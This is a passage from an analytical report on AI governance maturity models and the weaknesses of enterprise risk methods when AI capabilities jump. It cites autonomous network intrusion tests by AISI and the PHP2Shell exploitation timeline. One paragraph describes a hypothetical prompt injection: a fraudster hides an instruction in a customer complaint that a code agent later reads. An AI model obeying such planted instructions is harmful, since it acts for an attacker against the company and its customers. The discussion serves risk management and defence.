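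These figures come from ISACA, which sells the model, and cover companies that chose to be appraised. The companies also set their own objectives, so a cautious manager could reach 100% by setting easy ones. ISACA points out that every benchmark appraisal includes an independent check of the results. That check can confirm that a company met its objectives, but not that it would have missed them without CMMI.

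Academic studies give better evidence. Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter (2000) examined 30 software products from one large IT firm and found that those developed at higher maturity levels had fewer defects. The extra procedures took effort, but having fewer defects to fix saved more, so the products took less time and work overall. In a later study, Harter, Chris Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) analysed 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm and found that higher levels also made severe defects less likely.

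Each study looked at a single firm, so neither can show that every company would benefit. The 2012 study also found that higher maturity levels helped less when the software's requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. This matters for AI because nobody can write complete requirements for an agent that has to answer whatever a customer types.

Critics have long doubted that maturity levels suit companies that change quickly. James Bach, a software tester, argued in 1994 that Microsoft, Apple and several other successful software companies would probably rate at level 1. Companies can also treat reaching a level as the goal, particularly when a contract depends on it. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* warns that companies benefit from a level only when they concentrate on business results.

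### CMMI's own model for AI

In mid-2026 the CMMI Institute launched CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity, or AIM. ISACA reports that all 31 practice areas now contain material on AI, and nearly half of the individual practices have AI-specific additions. More than 25 experts wrote the content, and about 100 companies commented on it. AIM applies to companies that buy AI as well as those that build it. The institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026) also describes "crosswalks", tables that match CMMI practices to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 31000 and other standards, so a company can reuse its records.

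AIM groups its material into eight domains: data, development, people, safety, security, services, suppliers and virtual working. According to ISACA, an appraisal must cover data, security, and either development or services (or both), while safety and suppliers are optional. The example company could therefore earn an AIM rating without being appraised on suppliers, even though both its agents depend on one supplier. Anyone who relies on a rating needs to know which domains it covers, just as they need to know the scope of an ISO certificate.

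IBM Consulting sponsored the group that wrote the content and was also one of the three pilot companies, along with Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC), so the pilot was not an independent test. In an interview that ISACA published, GTSC described its main discovery: individual teams all over the company had put AI to good use, but each did so separately, and nobody was responsible for AI across the company. After the evaluation, GTSC appointed a chief AI officer, issued its first company-wide AI security policy and assigned an owner to each gap.

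These changes are sensible, and an outside appraiser may well have sped them up. GTSC's evidence of results is weaker. It reports that one team used AI to finish a job in about a month, having expected it to take three to four months without AI. A company could have had that benefit from AI without AIM. GTSC has not yet reported whether it has fewer incidents or catches them sooner.

### A questionnaire built on the NIST framework

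Dotan and colleagues wanted a model that any company could relate to a document it already knew, so they turned the recommendations in the NIST framework into 60 statements under nine topics, such as "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". Their earlier research suggested that a list of concrete actions might help, because 76% of large companies in 2022 reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing specialists in it or speaking publicly about it, but only 2% reported keeping a log of AI incidents.

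An assessor can score every statement or only the nine topics, and must give evidence for each score. The score depends on three things. Coverage is how much of the topic the company deals with. Robustness is whether the work is regular, well resourced and done by trained people. Input diversity is whether the company consults a wide range of people inside and outside it. Each counts as low (1 point), medium (2) or high (3), and the total determines the score:

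| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

On the topic of measuring harm, the example company's coverage is medium (2 points) because it tests its service agent for mistaken refunds and security flaws but not for unfair treatment of customers. Its robustness is high (3 points) because trained staff follow a written procedure. Its input diversity is low (1 point) because it has never asked the shops what goes wrong. The total of 6 points gives a score of 3.

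Companies can then average the scores for each NIST function. Dotan and colleagues suggest that a high average for Govern with low averages elsewhere may be a sign of "ethics washing", in which a company writes policies and largely ignores them. They also don't assume that every company improves in the same order. A start-up may test its product carefully for years before anyone writes a policy, while a large corporation may write the policy first.

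The ability to adapt when technology changes is probably the most important trait in the model for AGI-class risk. But it is only one of six ideals under robustness, which is one of three measures, so a company could score 4 while adapting slowly. Dotan and colleagues also acknowledge that assessors are likely to score the same company very differently, and that companies may learn to raise their scores without reducing harm. The model measures procedures, as the NIST framework does, but not whether they work.

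### What 750 simulated runs can show

*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) proposes a model specifically for agents, the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels and twelve domains and draws on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. It concentrates on "agent sprawl", which occurs when agents multiply faster than anyone can track them. Several teams may build agents for the same job, or staff may run agents that nobody approved. An agent may also be left without an owner, gather more permissions than it needs, or hand work to other agents without monitoring. The retired service agent that still has a login to the payment system would be an example of sprawl.

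Acharya tested the model with 750 simulation runs across five business scenarios and the five levels. Simulated companies at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at level 1, scored 94.3% lower on an index of sprawl, and had a 32.6% higher effective task completion rate.

A simulation's results follow from its assumptions. If a modeller assumes that a central register catches nine in ten ownerless agents, simulated companies with a register will have far fewer ownerless agents than those without one. More runs will make the difference more statistically significant, but they cannot show whether real registers catch nine in ten.

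A simulation might still show a company that two controls catch mostly the same agents, or that a monthly committee falls behind once staff create more than twenty agents a month. Acharya's result shows that his account of sprawl is internally consistent, but it is not evidence that the example company would have 96.4% fewer incidents at level 4. To test that, researchers would have to count incidents at real companies before and after they changed levels, and compare them with incidents at similar companies that stayed at the same level.

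### Scales for how much authority an agent has

The models above grade companies, and a higher level is always supposed to be better. Sure (2026), in *CAGE-1*, uses one of his scales differently. His "readiness levels" grade how much authority an agent has:

| Readiness level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0. Experimental | Run in a sandbox, with no sensitive data and no power to change anything |
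| 1. Assisted | Find and summarise approved information |
| 2. Supervised | Prepare actions that a person must approve |
| 3. Controlled | Carry out limited actions within set boundaries |
| 4. Assured | Carry out approved workflows under continuous monitoring, with evidence that someone can replay |

The example company's service agent is at level 3 for refunds up to $100 and at level 2 for anything larger. Moving it to level 4 would give it more chances to lose money without making the company more mature. The move is worthwhile only if the controls are strong enough.

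Sure grades those controls separately, from 0 to 4, in twelve areas such as authority, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. If the company's only protection against refund-splitting is a sentence in the agent's instructions, the control is "defined", level 2. A daily cap in the payment system is "enforced", level 3, because it works whether or not the agent follows its instructions. The cap becomes "assured", level 4, if the company also monitors it and can reconstruct each decision. Sure recommends level 3 or 4 in every high-risk area before an agent goes into production.

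In one of Sure's examples, which is close to the company's business, a finance agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000, but payments above $50,000 need a second approval. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it until the approval arrives. The tester then adds the approval and reruns the request to check that the payment goes through. A company could write this test in an afternoon. However, Sure presents his cases as illustrations and offers no data from companies that have used the method.

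*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a similar scale with five levels of allowed autonomy and predicts that most business agents will stay in the lowest three. Like Morris and colleagues, it separates an agent's authority from its capability, so a more capable model should get no new powers until someone decides to grant them.

### One company, three scores

Suppose an assessor had scored the example company at the start of the year, before it practised shutdowns or had a fallback model.

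| Area | Score | What the assessor found |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 4 | The board sets limits in dollars, and managers track results against them |
| Risk mapping | 3 | Both teams use the same procedure to list what could go wrong |
| Measurement | 3 | Staff recheck a sample of refunds under a company-wide procedure |
| Incident response | 1 | The supervisor on duty would have to work out how to stop an agent |
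| Supplier control | 1 | There is no fallback model and no list of what depends on the current one |

The average score is 12 ÷ 5, or 2.4, which would place the company between levels 2 and 3. But if every area must reach a level before the company can claim it, the company is at level 1.

A rival with scores of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 would also average 2.4, but it would be at level 2. If the AI developer that supplies both companies withdrew its model, the rival would have a basic plan for each agent. Strong governance would be little help to the example company, because no one there would know which systems had stopped or what to do next.

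Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a compromise between the two methods. Their index gives 60% of the weight to the weakest area and 40% to the average. They designed it for four areas scored from 0 to 1, but the same formula gives the example company 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 1.56. It also helps a company to compare ways of improving:

| Change | Average | Lowest | Weighted index |
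|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Incident response rises to 2 | 2.6 | 1 | 1.64 |
| Governance rises to 5 and measurement to 4 | 2.8 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Incident response and supplier control both rise to 2 | 2.8 | 2 | 2.32 |

The last two changes have the same effect on the average, but the index rises much more with the second, the only one that fixes the areas that could stop the business. Fixing incident response alone raises the index only a little because supplier control is still at 1, so Telukunta and colleagues advise companies to fund weak areas together when their scores are tied. They chose the 60% weight themselves, and a different weight would change the size of the gap.

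The board should see the lowest score first, with the five separate scores beneath it. A result such as "Level 1, because of incident response and supplier control" shows directors which areas need work. They don't need the average, which can rise every quarter while the most dangerous gap stays open. The lowest score has two weaknesses. A company that scores 1 in every area would get the same result as one that scores 1 in only two, and an unimportant area could hold the score down for years. The company can address both by setting a target for each area according to its risks and reporting every area that falls short.

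Directors should also ask what evidence the assessor saw. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) presents a maturity model that grades a single released version of an agent from 0 to 7. The researchers used AI models as judges and tested how far the grades depended on the evidence. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of 30 agents got the same result. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. A rise from 2 to 3 may therefore reflect different evidence rather than an improvement. The model also allows no grade above 2 on documents and code alone. A higher grade requires a demonstration that the safety controls work while the agent runs. The example company could likewise give no score above 2 for incident response until it has timed a shutdown.

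### An activity can exist and still not suit the danger

Telukunta and colleagues object to most existing maturity models because "they measure whether governance activities exist and how broadly they are adopted". A company may therefore score well while consistently doing the wrong thing. Suppose the service agent turns customers' complaints into bug reports, which the code agent reads. A fraudster without access to the code agent could still reach it by hiding an instruction in a complaint. The company might score well for testing each agent thoroughly, because no one had been asked to test what passes between them.

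Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 publicly described deployments of agents on their controls for single agents, interactions between agents, human supervision and day-to-day operation. All 35 fell into the lowest of five bands, and none showed any control on interactions between agents. In a separate collection of 62 incidents, such interactions played a part in 27%.

The result needs some caution because the study used public documents and counted anything undocumented as absent, so companies that keep their controls secret would score badly. The special index made little difference here, since at least 28 of the 35 would also have been in the lowest band on a plain average. The objection also applies in part to the CASE model, which mostly counts the kinds of control a company has in place. Its list is better for agents than those of older models, but only its top band requires a company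 to measure whether the controls are effective.

### Knowing the level without knowing what to do next

*Artificial intelligence maturity model* (Sadiq, Safie and colleagues, 2021) reviews 15 studies of AI maturity models published up to September 2020. Nine of the models only describe a company's present state. The other six give guidance on how to improve, and four of those also describe the present state. McClure and Gerdau (2026) complain in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* that a descriptive model can place a company at level 2 without explaining what the company must learn or change to reach level 3.

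The review predates AIM and the models for agents, which do offer guidance. Its findings on evidence may be less outdated. Only seven of the 15 models had been validated in any way. Sadiq and colleagues found no study that applied an existing model to a company, and researchers apparently preferred to develop new ones.

Several of the older models have a worse problem for a company preparing for AGI, because they count more AI as more maturity. One model from 2018 runs from the "non-algorithmic" company through the "automated" one to the "superintelligence enterprise", a level its author then thought difficult to reach. On such a scale, the example company could raise its score by removing the $100 refund limit. GTSC warns other companies not to confuse adoption with maturity, and a board should check which its consultants are measuring.

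### Level 4 needs a process that holds still

At level 4, a company understands its performance "in statistical terms", as wibas' *Maturity Level 4 Quantitatively Managed (CMMI-DEV)* puts it. It measures a process while it runs normally, works out how much the results usually vary, and investigates any result outside that range. This works well in a factory where the machines stay the same, but less well for an AI agent, which can change overnight.

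Suppose the service agent's error rate has settled at 0.2%, and staff recheck 1,000 refunds a month, so they expect to find two mistakes. A common rule is to investigate when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means seven or more mistakes. That would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 200, so the rule causes few false alarms.

The developer then releases a new model, and the error rate triples to 0.6%. The agent now makes about 90 mistakes a month. At $30 each, they cost $2,700, above the company's limit of $2,000. The sample of 1,000 will contain about six mistakes on average. There is roughly a 60% chance that it will contain fewer than seven, so the company would probably see nothing unusual in the first month.

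A good level 4 company would know that a new model makes the old baseline invalid, and would collect a new one. The example company took three months to recheck the 3,000 refunds behind its current error rate. If it changed models every two months, it would never finish a baseline. It could instead recheck all 500 of each day's refunds and reach 3,000 in six days, but this would take far more staff time. The figures would still cover only the errors that staff knew to look for, and checking refunds one at a time would miss refund-splitting.

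### Why basic discipline still matters

The best argument for using maturity models even when AI changes quickly is that a company can't react fast to a new AI model unless it has already done some slow and fairly dull work.

The developer might announce on a Monday that it will replace its model on Friday. A company at level 3 already has a list of the agents that use the model, an owner for each and a written set of tests. It can run its 300 attempted frauds against the new version on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the head of operations can decide whether to switch, wait or lower the refund cap. A company at level 1 may spend until Thursday finding out which of its systems use the model. Its best engineer might still get it ready in time if she is available that week.

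GTSC's experience fits this argument. It adopted a usage policy and technical controls before expanding its use of AI, and says governance guides that use rather than slowing it. This is one company's account, published by the owner of the model it tested. The Harter studies support the argument more strongly because disciplined teams at those firms produced fewer serious faults and, in the earlier study, also worked faster.

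The reply supports levels 2 and 3 better than it supports level 4. An inventory, a named owner and a repeatable test are still useful after the model changes, but a statistical baseline may not be. The example company would probably do best to raise incident response and supplier control to level 3 before it spends anything on moving measurement from level 3 to level 4. It could use the money it saves to practise switching models and time how long the switch takes.

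## Where enterprise risk methods fail when capabilities jump

A company that has practised switching models can react to a new one within days if it knows it needs to. It normally learns this from its risk register, whose ratings rest on three assumptions: someone can estimate the likelihood, the risk changes slowly between reviews, and the harm shows up in the company's own results. A capability jump can make all three false. A jump is an increase in what models can do that is large and fast relative to how often a company reviews its risks. The same improvement may therefore be a jump for a board that meets every quarter but a gradual change for a security team that monitors daily.

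### How fast hacking ability rose in 2026

The clearest measurements are of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them without help. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. A person would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had finished it before April.

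| AISI reported in | Model | Test network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones: small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower: includes industrial systems | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy: hardened, with no planted way in | None |
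| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 |

The May results came from a later version of a model that AISI had already tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a notable jump can happen without a new release. This is a problem for companies that wait for a product launch to reassess risk.

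The December results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) surprised AISI itself. It had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected it to hold "for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The fastest break-in cost about $50 in model usage. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A company that reviewed its risks at the end of June and again at the end of September would have missed the whole change from a model that never broke into the network to one that always did.

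*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's cautions about the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary OpenAI customer could do to a well-staffed bank, but better evidence of what criminals could do once a similar model is available without safeguards. AISI has found that open models, which anyone can download, match closed ones released four to seven months earlier, though it warns that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

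Part of the jump comes from how such tests work. A model that must complete 32 steps in a row and gets each one right 90% of the time will finish the chain in about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish in about 72%. Because a modest gain at each step can have such a large effect, there is reason to doubt that the models suddenly became far more intelligent, but the network's owner still faces the added risk.

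Irregular, the contractor that had set up the leaky sandboxes for Meta and Anthropic, found a more uneven rise. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy tasks, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting them, two skills that a risk register entry for "AI-assisted attacks" would probably merge. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

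The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in usage credits to organisations that searched their own software with Mythos Preview, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than better searching. In curl, a code library already checked heavily with other AI tools, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws matters for planning because more discoveries mean more updates to install, while better exploitation leaves less time to install each one.

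Harm has lagged behind AI capabilities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks but said none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The evidence is therefore much stronger for jumps in capability than for jumps in losses. A company still has to decide what to do with its risk ratings in the months between a jump in capability and any resulting harm.

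### Likelihoods without a track record

In 2024, security researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The bugs were worrying but stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). A risk manager could fairly have scored their likelihood of being exploited at 1 out of 5. In 2026, another group of researchers, with some help from AI, built working attacks from them. The score became wrong even though the bugs hadn't changed, because other people had become better at exploiting them.

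Any likelihood based on experience has this problem, because a past frequency is a guide to the future only while the conditions behind it last. The example company can keep the conditions for mistaken refunds steady by keeping the same model, but it has no such control over the people who might attack it.

The company's estimate for the $200 million theft, 1 in 10,000 a year, is even harder to verify. By the rule of thumb testers use when they have seen no failures, supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without a theft. An insurer could in principle collect the same evidence from 3,000 similar firms over ten years. But attackers would have quite different tools by the tenth year, and if most of the firms used the same AI model, they would not be 3,000 independent tests.

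In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Refund errors are a risk in his sense, while the theft is closer to uncertainty. A jump in capability can move other entries toward uncertainty too, at least until new evidence accumulates.

As defenders of ERM point out, ISO 31000 does not require numerical probabilities. A company may describe likelihood in words or write that it has no basis for an estimate. The problem lies mostly in ordinary practice, because a typical risk register has a box for a score from 1 to 5 but none for "unknown", and its software sorts the entries by score.

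Describing likelihood in words instead of numbers helps only to a point. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) found that readers of climate reports gave phrases such as "very unlikely" widely different meanings, even with the official definitions in front of them. And a company that can't support "1 in 10,000" can't support "remote" either. It can instead write a criterion that doesn't mention likelihood, such as "no single failure may cost more than the $30 million we have in cash and insurance". ISO 31000 allows such a criterion, but the company has to come up with it on its own.

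### How a heat map ranks the larger risk second

A heat map can be wrong even when the probabilities are known. A large bank might use the example company's likelihood scale but an impact scale for larger losses, where 4 means $10 million to $100 million and 5 means anything above that.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware in one division | 9%, scored 2 | $90 million, scored 4 | 8 | $8.1 million |
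| AI-assisted theft from client accounts | 0.9%, scored 1 | $5 billion, scored 5 | 5 | $45 million |

The theft is rated green, although its expected loss is more than five times that of the ransomware, which is rated amber and gets a treatment plan. Most of the distortion comes from the top impact band, which has no upper limit, so a loss of $5 billion scores the same as one of $101 million.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions. He also showed that they can do worse than chance when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as they do in many risk registers.

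One of his results is a particular problem for AGI-class risk, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains it for managers. Suppose a company wants every red risk on its map to have a larger expected loss than every green one. Then it can't colour any cell red in the row for the lowest likelihood. That row goes down to zero, so the cell with the $5 billion theft could also contain a $5 billion loss with a one-in-a-billion chance, which is an expected loss of $5. A red cell would therefore include trivial risks, while a green one would mean the $45 million risk gets no attention. Amber would only make both mistakes smaller. If the company added more rows, the lowest would still have the same defect.

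*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the scores with real quantities and probability distributions, which would put the bank's two risks in the right order. But this would not supply missing information. If the bank's experts agree only that the chance of the theft is between 0.01% and 10%, the expected loss could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $500 million. The heat map gives the theft a score of 5 for any chance up to 4%, where the expected loss is $200 million.

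An analyst could average over the range. If every percentage between 0.01% and 10% is equally plausible, the average chance is about 5%, and the expected loss is $250 million. If each tenfold step (0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and so on) is equally plausible, the average chance is about 1.4%, and the expected loss is $72 million. Both assumptions are common ways to represent ignorance, yet choosing between them changes the expected loss by a factor of more than three, for reasons that have nothing to do with theft. Reporting either figure alone would overstate how much the bank knows.

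People who use heat maps reasonably reply that the grid is useful mainly for the discussion it prompts, which critics often overlook. It gets managers from different departments to compare risks in an afternoon. Neither ISO 31000 nor COSO ERM requires anyone to multiply two scores, so the fault lies with this popular tool and the habit of using it to decide what the board sees, not with the frameworks.

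Sending every risk with an impact of 5 to the board would catch the bank's theft. But if a jump in capability pushed twenty entries into the top band at once, the directors would have no way to rank them. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, suggests that companies stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and instead map how the accident could happen, identify the most important controls and check that they are reliable. This approach works well for the theft, since the example company can test whether a payment needs a second signature without knowing how often someone will try to avoid it.

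### Averages that one loss can overturn

Expected loss predicts a month's total well for mistaken refunds, because each one is small. It is less reliable if losses from attacks are heavy-tailed, which means that a few enormous events account for much of the total.

Suppose the smallest theft from a payments firm is $10,000, and for every tenfold increase in size, the number of thefts at least that large falls to about a thirteenth. The average theft is then about $110,000, but half of all thefts are below $19,000 and only about 7% exceed the average. If a firm has suffered ten thefts, there is almost an even chance that none of them exceeded the average. Even with accurate records, the firm would probably underestimate what the next ten could cost.

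If the numbers fall off more slowly, to a tenth or more at each tenfold step, the average is infinite. In practice losses are limited, for example by all the money the firm holds, but past losses give no stable average to put in a register. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette (2010) found a tail of this kind in the number of personal records exposed by data breaches. Benjamin Edwards and colleagues (2016) fitted a milder curve, with a finite average, to later data on breaches. The two curves differ most for the largest events, which have the fewest examples.

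None of this contradicts ISO 31000 or COSO ERM, since a company can follow either without calculating an average. But it does weaken the advice to replace scores with numbers. For a heavy-tailed loss, limiting the damage is usually more useful than estimating it better. If a payment system can't send more than a fixed sum, the firm's payment losses are capped regardless of how the losses are distributed.

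### A quarter is a long time for an attacker

The researchers who had built working attacks on PHP reported the flaws to its maintainers, who spent months preparing a repair. News of the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, leaked before the repair was ready. The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026.

The first attempts came on 17 October, days before the fixes, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). The security firm OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, saw its first suspicious request about sixteen hours before the fixes (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). By 26 October, another set of decoys had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher had also confirmed 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, as SC Media UK reports in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks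 remain elusive*. He had deliberately made his servers easy to attack, so his result proves only that the attacks could work on some servers.

Five days passed between the fixes and those confirmed attacks. If a board meets every 91 days, the chance that a meeting falls within a given five-day period is about one in eighteen.

The damage was smaller than many people feared. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, published on 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls, but two days later Whittaker judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. It is hard to tell, because there could be few victims either because people rushed to install fixes or because the threat was exaggerated.

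Companies don't wait for a board meeting to install a security fix. Under COSO's Principle 15, a company reassesses its risks when a substantial change occurs, and under ISO 31000 it monitors them continually. These provisions answer the complaint about quarterly meetings, because a company that reviews its risks only on a fixed schedule isn't following either document.

It is less successful at identifying when the change occurred. Nothing about the example company changed in October, so a manager looking for substantial change inside the business would have found none. The better time to act was probably April, when a model appeared that was far ahead of trend at turning known flaws into working attacks. From then on, every register entry of the form "known weakness, but nobody can exploit it" deserved another look, and a company could have realised this without knowing that PHP would be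 next. COSO leaves it to each company to recognise such a change. The framework is partly at fault here, because a duty to respond to substantial change is of little use to a company that can't tell when one has happened.

Specialists also struggle to predict how fast capabilities will grow. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, models would progress to tasks about 2.8 times as long at the November rate and about 5.9 times as long at the February rate. If the February rate held, a company that built its annual plan on the November figure would have underestimated task length by a factor of about two. Two new models then beat both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Mythos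 Preview had completed all of the longest tasks in the set, so the test could no longer measure how far ahead it was.

Reviewing the risk register more often can also mean acting on claims that are later withdrawn. On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks' research team linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, and on 25 October it withdrew the statement. A risk manager who revised the register after each report would have had to reverse the change within two days.

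The NCSC now wants much faster action than most companies are used to. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants IT teams to install fixes within hours and to expose fewer systems to the internet. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. By that standard, an annual assessment from December 2025 is probably out of date before the next one is due, even if the company carried it out correctly.

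### Losses that land on someone else

Under ISO 31000, harm to outsiders affects a risk rating only if it also hurts the company, for instance through a lawsuit, or if the company chooses to count it. The company can't lose more than it has, but a more capable model can increase the harm to outsiders without limit.

If thieves took $200 million from the example company, its cash and insurance would cover $30 million, and the other $170 million would fall on the shops, their customers and perhaps the partner bank. At a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total expected loss is $20,000 a year, but the company bears only $3,000 of it (leaving aside the value of the business itself). A control that prevents the theft for $10,000 a year is therefore worth its cost overall, but not to the company. If better models made the theft ten times as likely, the expected loss to others would rise from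 $17,000 to $170,000 a year. Steven Shavell, an economist of law, analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem", in which a party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.

The gap can be wider for a developer. In AISI's December test, a typical successful break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage. If a criminal did the same to a haulage company, the company would bear the loss. It might never learn which model the criminal had used, in which case it could hardly sue the developer. The developer could therefore rate the risk as minor in its risk register, and that rating could be accurate for its own finances.

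ISO 31000 advises companies to consult the people a risk affects and lets them set objectives that include anything they care about. COSO ERM starts from a company's mission and core values, and ISO/IEC 42001 goes further by requiring an assessment of effects on individuals and society. But these provisions address outside harm only when a company wants to count it. A company can follow ISO 31000, consult everyone and still give their losses no weight, so the fault here is in the framework itself. A voluntary guide to managing a company's own risks could probably never have solved this problem. Courts and regulators can solve it by making the company pay for the harm or by requiring the control.

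### Many companies, one flaw

Suppose two AI developers announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or reveal their methods, to avoid helping attackers.

A risk manager at the example company couldn't do much with a five-point scale because she wouldn't know whether the company used the affected algorithms, how much effort an attack would take, or who else had found the weaknesses. If two developers could reach such results independently, a third party probably could too.

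She also couldn't fix the problem alone, because encryption has to match at both ends. The company can't adopt a new method for its payments until the bank and the card networks accept it. If a widely used cipher failed, it would fail for all of them at once.

A single company's risk register cannot show whether many companies will need help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 payments firms each have a 1% chance a year of a break-in that needs outside help, and the country has enough emergency contractors to help 30 of them. If the break-ins are independent, about ten firms will need help in a typical year, and the contractors will almost never run out. If all the firms depend on one cipher or one AI model, and the break-ins come from a flaw in it, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 firms need help in about one year in a hundred and none do in the other years. Every firm's register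 correctly shows 1% in both cases, but in the second case a firm that relied on that figure to plan for help would find far too few contractors when it needed them.

COSO's portfolio view doesn't help because it covers only the company itself, a limit of ERM that Michael Power criticised. ISO 31000 isn't enough either, though defenders are right that it has companies examine their external context, which could include what their competitors and suppliers depend on. A company can ask its contractor how many other clients would call on the same day, but it can't find out which models a thousand rivals use. That takes someone with a view of the whole market. In the EU, financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers for supervisors, partly so that supervisors can see where many firms depend on the same one. Despite this limitation in the framework, a company can still reduce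 its own exposure by planning to manage without outside help for a week or two.

### Guidance for emerging risks, and stress tests

ISO has already written guidance for the kind of risk a capability jump poses, and it deserves more credit than critics usually give it. ISO/TS 31050, a technical specification from October 2023, supplements ISO 31000 for emerging risks, which it characterises by their newness, a shortage of data and a lack of the knowledge needed to make decisions. It recommends a continuing cycle in which staff collect early signals, interpret them and pass the results to people who can act on them. It also emphasises resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and adapt, so that a company does not depend entirely on having predicted the right event.

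ISO/TS 31050 answers much of the complaint about missing track records, because a company that follows it has to treat its ignorance as part of the risk. It also helps with speed, if staff look for signals every week. In April, the example company's head of engineering might have read AISI's results and asked which old ratings depended on attackers being less skilled. But the document is guidance, and it doesn't set how often to repeat the cycle or the level at which a signal calls for action. Of two companies that follow it, one could install its PHP fixes that night while the other added the matter to January's agenda. A company can also follow it and ignore losses that fall on others. Few firms seem to use it, at least compared with ISO 31000, so the average risk department may still have problems that ISO has already published guidance on.

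Stress tests go further because nobody has to estimate a likelihood. A company assumes something bad has happened and works out whether it would survive. In a reverse stress test, the company assumes it has failed and looks for possible causes.

Suppose the example company pays out $20 million a day to its shops. Mistaken refunds, capped at $60,000 a day, would take 500 days to cost it $30 million. A flaw in the payment code that diverted every payment would cost that much in a day and a half, and $200 million in ten days. The company's survival therefore depends on how long a diversion could go unnoticed. If staff compare each day's payments with what the shops were owed before releasing the next day's, the loss should stop at about $20 million. They need to use the bank's records, since the same flaw might falsify the company's own. The company can identify this check as its most important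 control without deciding whether the chance of such a theft is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

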